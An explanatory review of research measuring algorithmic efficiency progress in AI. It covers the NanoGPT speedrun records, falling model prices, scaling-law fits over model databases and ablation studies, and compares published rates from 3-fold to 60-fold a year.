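*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) applies the fixed-target method to practice data, because a robot that learns by trial and error may wear out or break long before its owner runs out of computing power. The paper uses learning curves from published papers to measure how many frames or time steps a program needs to reach a given score.

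The practice needed to match DQN, a program from 2015, halved every 11 months, as measured by median score on 57 Atari video games. With other programs' scores as the target, the halving time ranged from 10 to 18 months. For simulated bodies learning to move, it was 5 to 24 months when the program received exact positions and 4 to 9 months when it had to learn from images.

These rates can't serve as estimates of growth in A, because a program can need less practice simply by doing more computing. Rainbow, a later program, needed less than a tenth of the practice after researchers retuned it to learn more from each frame. Dorner cites a 32-fold increase in computing per frame for this kind of tuning. If both figures apply to the same run, total computing roughly tripled. Dorner notes that most of the other improvements added far less computing.

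Progress was also uneven. The Atari record barely improved in 2016, then improved quickly again in 2017 after researchers found a way to predict the whole range of possible scores instead of just the average. Dorner suggests that researchers had used up most of the easy improvements by the end of 2015 and that the new method made more of them available. The neural network in Stockfish seems to have had a similar effect.

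Such trends cannot continue for long. For example, the training one simulated walker needed to reach a fixed score halved every five months. Dorner calculates that at this rate a single time step of training would be enough within six and a half years, which is almost certainly impossible.

### A contest to train GPT-2 faster

The most detailed recent record comes from a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. Entrants train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text, meaning that it gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of about 1 in 27 on average. Entrants may change almost anything except the data, and they must repeat the run enough times to show that the result wasn't luck.

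The contest started from code by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that took 45 minutes to run. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), a copy of the contest's page, lists the first 21 records. The table shows some of them.

| Record | Date | Minutes | Main change | Time saved over previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2024 | 45 | Starting point | – |
| 2 | June 2024 | 31.4 | Better learning rate and encoding of word positions | 30% |
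| 3 | October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon, a new rule for updating the network | 21% |
| 5 | October 2024 | 15.2 | Several changes to the network's design | 32% |
| 9 | November 2024 | 8.2 | Extra connections between layers, and other changes | 24% |
| 12 | November 2024 | 5.0 | A faster library for attention, which relates each word to earlier ones | 30% |
| 19 | January 2025 | 3.1 | Lower-precision arithmetic in the output layer, and other changes | 8% |
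| 21 | January 2025 | 2.9 | Smaller batches of text | 2% |

According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record then stayed near three minutes until July 2025 and fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds that autumn. By March 2026, the research organisation METR (2026) had counted 77 records, with a best time of 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds), 31 times as fast as the starting time. In June, Wang (2026) reported that an AI-driven project had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

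Gains per record have shrunk about tenfold. The 20 improvements up to January 2025 each cut the record time by 13% on average, and the 56 after that by 1.3%. Some of this decline is because early entries often bundled several changes. Progress over time slowed much less. The record time halved every two months at first, and after the stall in 2025 it halved again in about eight months.

Early progress was probably fast in large part because contestants could draw on existing research. METR classified each record, with help from an AI model, by where its main idea came from. Techniques taken directly from existing papers and software account for a 6.7-fold speed-up, adapted techniques for 3.0-fold and ideas invented in the contest for 1.6-fold. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was based mainly on a new idea, compared with a third of the later ones. Once contestants had used up the existing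 research, gains per record would have fallen even if new ideas were no harder to find.

To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know how much work went into each record, including failed attempts. METR (2026) estimated in July that a further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At that price, halving the time again would take about 69 such steps, or about $170,000. A similar estimate for 2024 would show how quickly the cost has risen.

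The contest may also overstate progress on larger models. Its organisers agree that some of the tricks probably won't work at scale. When they applied the methods of October 2024 to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, matching the full-size GPT-2 on one language test cost $233, compared with $576 using Karpathy's code. The methods cut the cost by a factor of 2.5, but they had made the small model more than three times as fast to train. Other ideas have spread, such as Muon, which developers have since used to train two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

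### How much of the 700-fold fall is hardware?

Cunningham and colleagues give a much larger gain, with the time needed to reach GPT-2's level falling 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Their figure starts from 2019 methods, whereas the contest started from Karpathy's 2024 code, which was already efficient. METR traces a figure of 707 to Parker Whitfill, a co-author of the paper, and describes it as a speed-up on fixed hardware, so newer chips don't contribute to it directly.

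The paper defines A by the fall in operations, which was smaller than the 700-fold fall in time. METR reports that Whitfill and another researcher, Hans Gundlach, both find that the number of operations needed has fallen about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. Over seven years, that is a 27- to 41-fold fall, equivalent to efficiency doubling every 16 to 18 months, almost the same rate as for AlexNet. The remaining factor of roughly 17 to 26 comes from performing operations faster on the same chip, for example by using numbers with fewer bits or moving less data in and out of memory.

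Part of that remaining factor still depends on hardware. Arithmetic on numbers stored in fewer bits is much faster only on chips built for it, so the old code, which wasn't written for modern chips, looks especially slow on one. Christiano's distinction between better methods and adaptation to bigger computers applies here too.

A similar figure often quoted alongside this one includes gains from better hardware. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that training the full-size GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026, a 600-fold fall. Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* that the price of an operation fell about 11-fold between 2019 and 2024. Dividing 600 by 11 leaves about a 55-fold fall from better methods, or 1.8-fold a year.

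That probably overstates hardware's contribution. Gundlach uses a peak speed for the H100 that the chip reaches in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic only when it can skip half the numbers in a matrix. Without that skipping, the peak speed is half as high, which lowers hardware's contribution to about 5.5-fold and raises that of methods to about 110-fold. Counted in doublings, hardware then accounts for a little over a quarter of the fall in cost, down from almost two fifths in the original estimate.

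METR also mentions a roughly 75-fold cost reduction from Gundlach's work, which seems to contradict the other figures. That reduction matches a fall from $50,000 in 2019 to the $672 that Karpathy spent in 2024, so it leaves out the past two years and includes savings from cheaper chips.

None of these comparisons accounts well for data. The contest keeps the text fixed, so it can't measure gains from better text. Gundlach estimates that better data, together with better use of it, could raise the contest's 30-fold gain to about 300-fold. But this estimate depends on how many times OpenAI passed its text through GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI never published that number, and Gundlach thinks the assumed value could be wrong by a factor of three.

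### The falling cost of use

Better methods can also reduce the computation needed to run a trained model. In image recognition, this fell about as fast as the computation needed for training. Within five years of AlexNet, a network could match its accuracy with 18 times fewer operations per image, so efficiency doubled every 15 months.

Companies rarely publish the number of operations behind a language model's answers, but they do publish prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the price per token by the number of tokens each model used to complete a test. Their main test was GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For prices between April 2024 and November 2025, they fitted the equation

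ln(price) = a + b × ln(s / (1 − s)) + c × t,

where s is the share of questions answered correctly and t is time in years. The coefficient c describes how the price of a given score changes with time. If c is −1.53, the price falls by a factor of e^1.53, or 4.6, each year.

Prices can also fall because companies accept lower profits. Gundlach and colleagues therefore rely on open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition should keep their price close to the cost of the computing. They also leave out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one, and the remaining models make up the price frontier.

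| Models included | Yearly fall in price | After removing hardware | 90% interval after removing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, all | 5.3-fold | 3.7-fold | 1.7 to 8.1 |
| Frontier, open-weight | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| All | 3.8-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.5 to 4.8 |
| All open-weight | 1.2-fold | 0.85-fold | 0.4 to 1.7 |

The estimate for methods is the 3.2-fold fall in the second row. To remove the effect of cheaper hardware, they assumed that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year and multiplied 4.6 by 0.7. But the title of the source they cite gives a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar, which is a 23% fall in cost. Dividing 4.6 by 1.3 gives a 3.5-fold fall instead, and the difference is small compared with the width of the interval.

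The choice of models affects the estimate far more. Including all open-weight models lowers it to 0.85, which would mean methods got slightly worse. Gundlach and colleagues argue that buyers choose from the frontier and that developers of other models may care more about speed or other abilities. That is a fair reason to prefer frontier models, and the fixed-target method always follows the record holders too. But keeping only models that improve on earlier ones in score or price also leaves out evidence of stagnation. Dorner noticed the same problem with Atari, where fitting only the new records sometimes produced short doubling times despite long periods without progress.

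The rate also varies with the score. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest, so the 3.2-fold figure averages very different rates. But the cost of getting the best available score rose 3- to 18-fold a year on the tests studied, because the leading models were larger and produced longer reasoning.

*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) cites a much steeper fall. The price of matching GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell 280-fold in two years. That price halved 4.1 times a year, while the computation needed for AlexNet-level training halved 0.75 times a year. But the fall in price includes cheaper hardware and any fall in profit margins, and it covers the first two years of a new market.

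### What a fixed score leaves out

A small model can reach a high score with little computing through distillation, which means training it with the help of a large model, for example on examples the large model generated. Suppose the large model took 100 units of computing to train and the small one reaches the same score with 2. The record then shows a 50-fold gain, although the two models together took 102 units. Gundlach and colleagues count distillation as progress, which makes sense for users, who pay only for the small model. But a developer without access to a large model couldn't achieve the same saving, so the gain doesn't show that creating the ability itself now takes one-fiftieth of the computing.

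A model that uses little compute may also score well because its training data included the test questions or similar ones. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) describes a possible case. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record, but it only tied with two rivals on a separate set of puzzles. This problem is less likely in the GPT-2 contest, because entrants can't change the training text. But they have chosen dozens of changes by how well they work on the same validation text, so some of the gain may be specific to that text.

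Even without such problems, two models with the same score can differ in other ways. Kaliaperumal compares GPT-5.6 Luna, a budget model, with GPT-5.5, the flagship OpenAI released eleven weeks earlier. Luna scored higher on seven of ten tests of professional and agentic work, at a fifth of the price per token. On a test of recalling details from long documents, Luna scored 41.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.5%. The estimated gain in efficiency therefore depends on which test is the target.

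Finally, each test is useful for only a few years. Kaliaperumal estimates that the language test GLUE could separate strong models for about two years and MMLU for about four, and expects SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, to last two. Once the best models score close to 100%, developers turn to harder tests and few people try to reach the old score with less computing. A series based on the old test then understates what current methods could do. A series that restarts with each new test overstates progress, because it mostly covers the period just after a first success that took a lot of computing. Neither series can show whether progress slows over a decade, which is one reason some researchers instead fit a single statistical model to hundreds of AI systems.

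## Statistical estimates from databases of AI models

The fixed-target method uses only the few models that hold a record at one score. The alternative is to record the date, size, training data and score of hundreds of models and fit a single equation to all of them. If later models do better than earlier ones with the same resources, the fit attributes the difference to better methods and expresses it as yearly growth in efficiency.

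### A scaling law with a date in it

These equations build on scaling laws, which are formulas for how a neural network's errors shrink as developers make it larger and train it on more data. For language models, the measure of error is usually the loss, as in the GPT-2 contest. Returns diminish steeply, and developers may need ten times the resources to cut part of the loss by a few per cent.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, added the calendar to such a law. With the letters changed to avoid confusion with β and λ, their equation is

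L = G N^(−p) e^(−ut) + H T^(−q) e^(−vt).

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), T is the number of tokens of training text, and t is the time in years since a reference date. The first term is the error from the model's limited size, and the second is the error from limited text. The exponents p and q describe how fast these errors shrink as N and T grow, while u and v describe how fast they shrink each year if N and T stay the same. G and H are constants that depend on the test.

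The best fit has p = 0.068, q = 0.040, u = 0.004 and v = 0.036. For a model with 100 times as many parameters and 100 times as much training text as the smallest values in the data, the fitted terms in the reference year are 1.82 and 1.80 on a test made of Wikipedia articles. The predicted loss is their sum, 3.62, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 37. Five years later, the first term is 2% smaller and the second is 16% smaller. A model of the same size trained on the same amount of text then has a predicted loss of 1.79 + 1.50 = 3.29, or a probability of about 1 in 27.

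A developer using the old methods would need 1.34 times as many parameters and 90 times as much text to get the same result. Training takes roughly 6 × N × T operations, so this would require about 120 times as much compute. Efficiency grows at a yearly rate of u/p + v/q = 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96, so it doubles every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues report a median doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

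In this example nearly all the progress comes from better use of text, but the data don't support such a precise split. Neither u nor v differs significantly from zero. When Ho and colleagues refitted the equation to resampled data, a high value of one usually came with a low value of the other. The fit therefore estimates the total much more reliably than its two parts.

The data cover 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and judged each by how well it predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. The ten best versions together give a doubling time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

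Some of the measured gain may come from changes in testing. Later models could often read a longer passage before each prediction, which lowers the loss. A rough calculation in the paper suggests this effect could be 10% to 60% as large as the yearly gain from methods. Better methods are part of what made longer passages possible, so it isn't obvious how much of the effect to subtract.

### Image recognition

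Erdil and Besiroglu had already applied the approach to more than 100 image-recognition models tested on ImageNet in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). Their equation multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for computing and one for data, so that a shortage of either limits accuracy. They found that efficiency doubled about every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

The fixed-target estimate was that the computation needed to match AlexNet's accuracy halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the difference from their own estimate partly to AlexNet being an easy target. In their fitted equation, the computation needed for 60% accuracy on the first guess halves every 7.7 months, while the amount needed for 88% halves every three weeks. Early methods would have needed nearly unlimited computation to reach 88%, so the requirement falls extremely fast once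 better methods are available.

They also suggest that the AlexNet study missed gains from faster software libraries. That explanation is less convincing because both studies mostly count operations, and a faster library performs the same operations in less time.

### Dividing the credit

Erdil and Besiroglu also asked how much of the improvement between two models came from better methods and how much from greater resources. The answer depends on which is added first. Suppose better methods alone would raise accuracy from 60% to 70%, more computing alone would raise it to 72%, and both together would raise it to 78%. Methods add 10 points if they come first but only 6 if they come second. Averaging over both orders gives 8 points for methods and 10 for computing. These averages are Shapley values, which were developed to divide gains among cooperating players.

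Both studies used them. The table shows some of the results.

| Earlier model | Later model | Better methods | More computing and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Images* | | | |
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 75% |
| *Language* | | | |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 41% | 59% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 19% | 81% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 7% | 93% |

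Across all the pairs of models examined, methods account for 25% to 70% of the improvement in image recognition and 5% to 40% in language. Their share falls over time in both fields. It can fall even if methods improve as quickly as before, because training compute can grow faster. For example, GPT-3 followed the 2018 Transformer within three years. At the estimated rate, better methods would have increased efficiency at most 20-fold in that time, while GPT-3's developers increased training compute by far more.

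Methods look more important over a longer period. Extrapolating their doubling time, Ho and colleagues calculate that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, while the computing used for the largest models rose about a millionfold. By these figures, methods account for 14 of the 34 doublings in effective compute. But no pair of models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested key innovations at small scale and could account for a gain of less than 10-fold. From other published work, they estimate that the innovations they did not test contributed less than another 10-fold, for a total below 100-fold.

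Using the same database to compare Transformers with other designs, Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer reduced the computing needed to reach a given loss roughly 7-fold, with an interval of 3 to 46. This is equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. The fixed-target study of translation found a 61-fold reduction, but it compared two particular systems three years apart, so that figure includes other improvements too.

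### Joining many tests on one scale

Predicting Wikipedia text is a poor test of current models, which developers train to answer questions, write software and solve mathematical problems. Tests of those abilities soon become too easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 38 tests into one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI updates, uses the same method with different units.

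They assume that a model's score on a test follows the S-shaped curve

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − H))),

where C is the model's capability, H is the test's difficulty and s describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted all these numbers at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both of their tests.

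Because the units are arbitrary, the paper sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. The formula predicts that they score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, respectively. Harder tests separate the two models much more clearly, and the scale combines the evidence from all of them.

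A single capability number leaves out differences between models. Claude models do better on a software test than their overall capability predicts, and worse on a test of recognising places in photographs. The formula still predicts most scores fairly well, and it does not require capability to rise with time or computing, so it is useful for measuring how capability relates to either.

To get from capability to efficiency, Ho, Denain and colleagues use

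C = k ln F + m,

where F is training compute, k is the gain in capability from more computing and m is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Each generation contains models of several sizes built with the same methods and data, so differences within it should reflect computing alone. The average k is 0.168, which means that doubling the computing adds 0.12 units of capability.

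With k fixed, they calculated m for every model with known training compute. Among models at the frontier of capability, m rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. This means it halved every 4.6 months, roughly half the time in the earlier estimate for language models. Depending on which LLaMA generation they use to estimate k, plausible estimates range from no progress to a 50-fold reduction a year.

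### Computing and time rose together

The range is wide because developers used more computing and better methods in the same years, which makes it hard to separate the two causes in any of these fits. The data on US productivity and research effort have the same weakness.

On the capability scale, the frontier rose about 0.55 units a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the training compute of frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year, or by about 1.5 in natural logarithms. Compute then contributes 1.5 × k units to the yearly rise, and methods account for the rest. The table shows this split for four values of k from the capability study.

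| Source of k | k | Yearly rise from computing | Yearly rise from methods | Implied yearly fall in computing needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 models | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 22-fold |
| Average of three generations | 0.168 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 6-fold |
| LLaMA 2 models | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.5-fold |
| All models together | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 2.7-fold |

Every row adds up to 0.55 units, so the overall trend in capability cannot show which row is right. The implied rates are close to the paper's 20, 6, 4 and 2.7. A small change in k has a large effect on the implied rate because, if computing does less for capability, methods must have done more, and each unit of capability that methods add is also equivalent to more computing.

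The lowest rate is probably too low. It comes from plotting capability against compute for all models, regardless of date. The models with the most compute also tend to have the best methods, so the slope includes some of the gains from methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues note this bias.

One remedy is to regress capability on training compute and release date together. This gives a 20-fold fall each year in the compute needed for a given capability, with an interval of 7 to 40. That estimate may be too high. Outsiders have to estimate the training compute of many models, and random errors in those estimates weaken the apparent link between compute and capability. Release dates have no such errors, so the regression tends to attribute some of the effect of compute to the release date. The same data give an estimate of 2.7-fold or 20-fold, depending on the method.

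Estimating k within a family of models avoids both problems in principle. But there were only four models from each LLaMA generation, and the estimate of k is much lower for LLaMA 3.1 than for the other two generations, which the researchers could not explain.

The problem affects the earlier language study less, because its models span eight orders of magnitude in training compute and academic groups kept publishing small models while companies built large ones. Comparing small and large models from the same year gives some information about the effect of compute that is independent of the year. Ho and colleagues still list the correlation among their main limitations.

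### Comparing models directly

A simpler check is to compare the training compute of models with similar capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues divided their capability scale into overlapping bands. In each band, they started with the first model to reach it and tracked each later model that used less training compute than any before it. The compute needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10.

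The results don't vary smoothly with capability. Two of the lower bands give gains of 5-fold and 3-fold, two bands slightly above them give 400-fold and 300-fold, and the two highest give 2-fold. Each band contains only 6 to 12 models, so one unusual model can change the slope completely. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. The gap reflects the two companies' choices about how much compute to use, but treated as a trend, it would imply a 244-million-fold gain in a year.

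The earlier study of language models found less variation, but its estimates still depended on which model was being matched. The computing needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, compared with every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, a larger model from the same year.

Direct comparisons don't require estimating k, but they lose the main advantage of a statistical fit, which is that no single model has much influence. They are most useful as a check on the fit. A median of 10-fold makes the estimate of 6-fold more plausible, although both come from the same scores and training compute figures.

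### Why published rates run from 3-fold to 60-fold

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year for the fall in computing needed to reach a given capability. Over two years, that compounds to a fall of between 9-fold and 3,600-fold.

One estimate near the bottom of the range comes from the length of tasks that AI systems can do. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length, in human working time, of tasks that the model completes with 50% success. Tadepalli, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) attribute 46% of the growth in time horizons to better methods and the rest to compute. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, and doubling efficiency lengthens time horizons as much as doubling compute does, efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year.

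*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI newsletter by Anson Ho, puts the rate of algorithmic progress at several-fold a year and possibly 10-fold or more. The highest estimate is in Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

| Estimate | Period of the data | Training included | Yearly fall in computing needed | Doubling time |
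|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, images | from 2012 | all | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues, language | 2012–2023 | initial training | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues, time horizons | – | all | about 3.5-fold | 7 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, many tests | mainly 2023–2025 | all | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| Epoch AI newsletter | recent | all | possibly 10-fold or more | under 4 months |
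| MIRI, many tests | 2023–2025 | all | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. The 2012–2023 study measures pre-training, the initial stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers now add further stages, in which a model practises solving problems or learns to follow instructions. The MIRI estimate includes these later stages, which can raise test scores a great deal for little extra training compute.

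Some of the measured gain in training efficiency comes from shifting computing from training to use. Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before answering, and in the data of Ho, Denain and colleagues, every model that advanced the capability frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. If such a model matches an older one's performance using a tenth of the training compute but ten times as much compute per answer, the data show a 10-fold gain in training efficiency but omit the extra compute per answer.

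Better data can have a similar effect. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay on the researcher's blog beren.io, attributes most measured progress to data rather than to network design or training methods. It suggests that Llama 2 (2023) probably contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008 than Qwen3 (2025). Few people want that information and no major test measures it, so developers can drop such text and spend the computing on mathematics and programming. The computing needed for a good score then falls faster than the computing needed to reproduce all the information in the older model.

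None of the fits can separate better data from better use of the same data. A test on Wikipedia text would miss most of the benefit of training on carefully chosen mathematics problems, which is another reason to expect a higher rate of progress from newer tests.

The choice of models also widens the range of estimates. MIRI's line runs through the models that reached a given level with the least training compute so far, so it leaves out evidence of stagnation, as the price frontier did. When Ho, Denain and colleagues followed the models with the best methods instead of those with the highest capability, their estimate rose from 6-fold to 9-fold. On this evidence, the choice of models explains only a small part of the gap between 3-fold and 60-fold.

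Errors also matter more over short periods. Leading companies often don't publish training compute, so outsiders must estimate it. If the estimate for the last model in a series is too low by a factor of three, the estimated yearly rate of progress will be 1.7 times too high over two years but only 1.1 times too high over eleven. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of efficiency inside AI companies as one of the biggest unknowns in their model of AI research.

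Several estimates near 3-fold agree closely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists halving times of 8 months from the 2012–2023 estimate, 6 months from a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 7½ months from falling prices for open-weight models. But the first concerns training models up to 2023, the second is a guess, and the third concerns the cost of using models in 2024 and 2025. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three measurements of the same quantity would be.

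The best-supported estimate of algorithmic progress in pre-training up to 2023 is about 3-fold a year, though its interval runs from under 2-fold to over 6-fold. The rate was probably higher for the broader abilities of models since 2023, where the data are consistent with anything from about 3-fold to 20-fold a year. Establishing a 60-fold rate would require either very accurate figures for training compute or confirmation over a longer period.

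### Is progress speeding up?

Most of these equations assume a constant rate of progress, so their good fit is not evidence that progress was steady. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against reading their result that way. They had too few early models to estimate a separate rate for each year.

Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate of algorithmic progress had changed. Their model allowed one rate before a chosen year and another after it, and they tried each year from 2016 to 2020. The later rate was always faster, but usually only slightly. Splitting the data at the start of 2017 gave a large difference, but splitting it at neighbouring years did not. The test could not have detected a moderate speed-up or slowdown.

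The capability scale shows a clearer change. The best-fitting break in the trend falls in April 2024, when growth at the frontier rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. If k stayed at 0.168 and training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, the yearly gain in efficiency rose from about 1.8-fold to 13-fold. When capability growth doubles, it can imply a much larger increase in efficiency growth, because compute accounts for most of the earlier capability growth but a much smaller share of the later growth.

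That calculation is at least as uncertain as the estimate of k, and the break itself is not firmly established. When Ho, Denain and colleagues ran the same procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it produced a false positive in 38% of cases on average. But the break comes shortly before the first reasoning models, and METR's time horizons also began to double faster in 2024. A real acceleration seems more likely than a false alarm, though part of it may come from the extra computation that reasoning models use for each answer.

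No broad dataset shows a slowdown. The 2-fold yearly gains in the two highest capability bands are weak evidence of one, because those bands contain only eight and six models. AI companies also hired many more researchers in these years, so ideas could be getting harder to find even if algorithmic progress were accelerating.

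## Retraining experiments that remove one innovation at a time

Ablation experiments measure how much individual ideas improve efficiency, whereas statistical fits estimate only how fast efficiency grew overall. Researchers train a modern network, train it again with one component swapped for its older equivalent, and measure how much more computing the altered network needs to reach the same loss. If the original reaches that loss with 10 units of computing and the altered one needs 15, the component makes training 1.5 times as efficient. Everything else, including the training text, stays the same, so researchers don't have to separate the component's effect from the effects of the budgets and data of its time.

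Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues produced the most detailed accounting of this kind, to explain the statistical estimate that language models had become about 22,000 times as efficient by 2023.

### Small changes to a small transformer

The researchers used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about one thirty-fifth the size of the smallest GPT-2. They tried at least three learning rates for each version and compared how much compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. At that loss, a model gives the correct next token a probability of only about 1 in 200.

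| Newer component | What it replaces | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation (keeping the network's internal numbers in a stable range) before each layer | The same step after each layer | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a rule for updating the network | Plain gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | The original transformer's encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
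| A simpler form of normalisation | The standard form | 1.09-fold |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | under 1.05-fold |

These gains, excluding the one from the update rule, multiply to about 3.6-fold. But when Gundlach and colleagues restored the older components all at once, the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the old-style one.

Components that work only together could explain the gap. Suppose two changes do nothing alone but together halve the computing needed. Removing either one doubles the computing needed, so two separate ablations each measure a factor of two, and multiplying them gives four. The size of the overlap is uncertain, though. Comparing individual training curves instead of fitted trends gives a combined gain of 2.7-fold.

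Gundlach and colleagues also trained an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text one token at a time and was the standard design before the transformer. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. They then looked for estimates of the gains from innovations that are hard to test at this size. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, might contribute a factor of 2, better ways of splitting text into tokens 1.7, and better data at most 3. Multiplying these by the 7.9 gives about 80, which leaves a factor of 275 unexplained.

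### Savings that grow with scale

These small runs took about 10^15 operations. Gundlach and colleagues compare them with runs of around 10^22, where the trend for notable models stood in 2023, though the top models used more. A method can save far more in a large run than in a small one.

Suppose loss falls as computing to the power −0.05 under an old method and −0.06 under a new one. If the new method uses C operations, the old one matches it when

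C_old^(−0.05) = C^(−0.06), so C_old = C^1.2.

The saving, C_old / C, grows as C^0.2, so the improvement is scale-dependent. In a run 100,000 times as large, the saving is 10 times as large (100,000^0.2 = 10). A method that needs half as much computing as the old one in a small test therefore needs a twentieth as much in the large run, even though the method itself is unchanged.

To look for such differences, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They estimated that no model can reduce the loss below 1.9, because text is never fully predictable, and subtracted that amount from every loss. The remaining loss was proportional to compute to the power −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for modern transformers. To match a transformer's loss, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to the transformer's compute to the power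 1.39 (0.093 / 0.067), so the transformer's saving grows as its compute to the power 0.39. In the experiments, the saving rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the transformer's compute grew about 30-fold.

The old-style transformer had an exponent of −0.089, so the later components barely changed the slope. Changing the update rule hardly affected it either.

A second scale-dependent improvement is in how developers divide computing between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in computing for a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow at about the same rate, a rule named after their model Chinchilla. The formulas in the Gundlach paper give a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens under the Kaplan rule,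 and about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens under the Chinchilla rule. The two rules give similar results at around 10^20 operations, but the Kaplan rule wastes more and more computing beyond that.

Projected to 2023 budgets, the gains add up as follows.

| Source of the gain | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers sized by the 2020 rule | 352-fold | 72% |
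| From the 2020 rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other innovations, including mixture of experts | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The total leaves out tokenisation and data because Gundlach and colleagues consider the published estimates for them too uncertain. It is within a factor of seven of the 22,000-fold estimate. They also mention Parker Whitfill's argument that this estimate may itself be about ten times too high, which would account for the whole gap.

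### Projecting across five orders of magnitude

The total depends on an extrapolation that Epoch AI's newsletter calls heroic. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, so the 352-fold figure is for an LSTM trained with about 100,000 times as much compute as any in the study. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the results at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

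Gundlach and colleagues gave a total of 6,930-fold in the abstract on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, but halved it in the revised paper, which includes larger LSTMs. The two scale-dependent changes account for close to 90% of the doublings in both versions, so this share looks more secure than the total.

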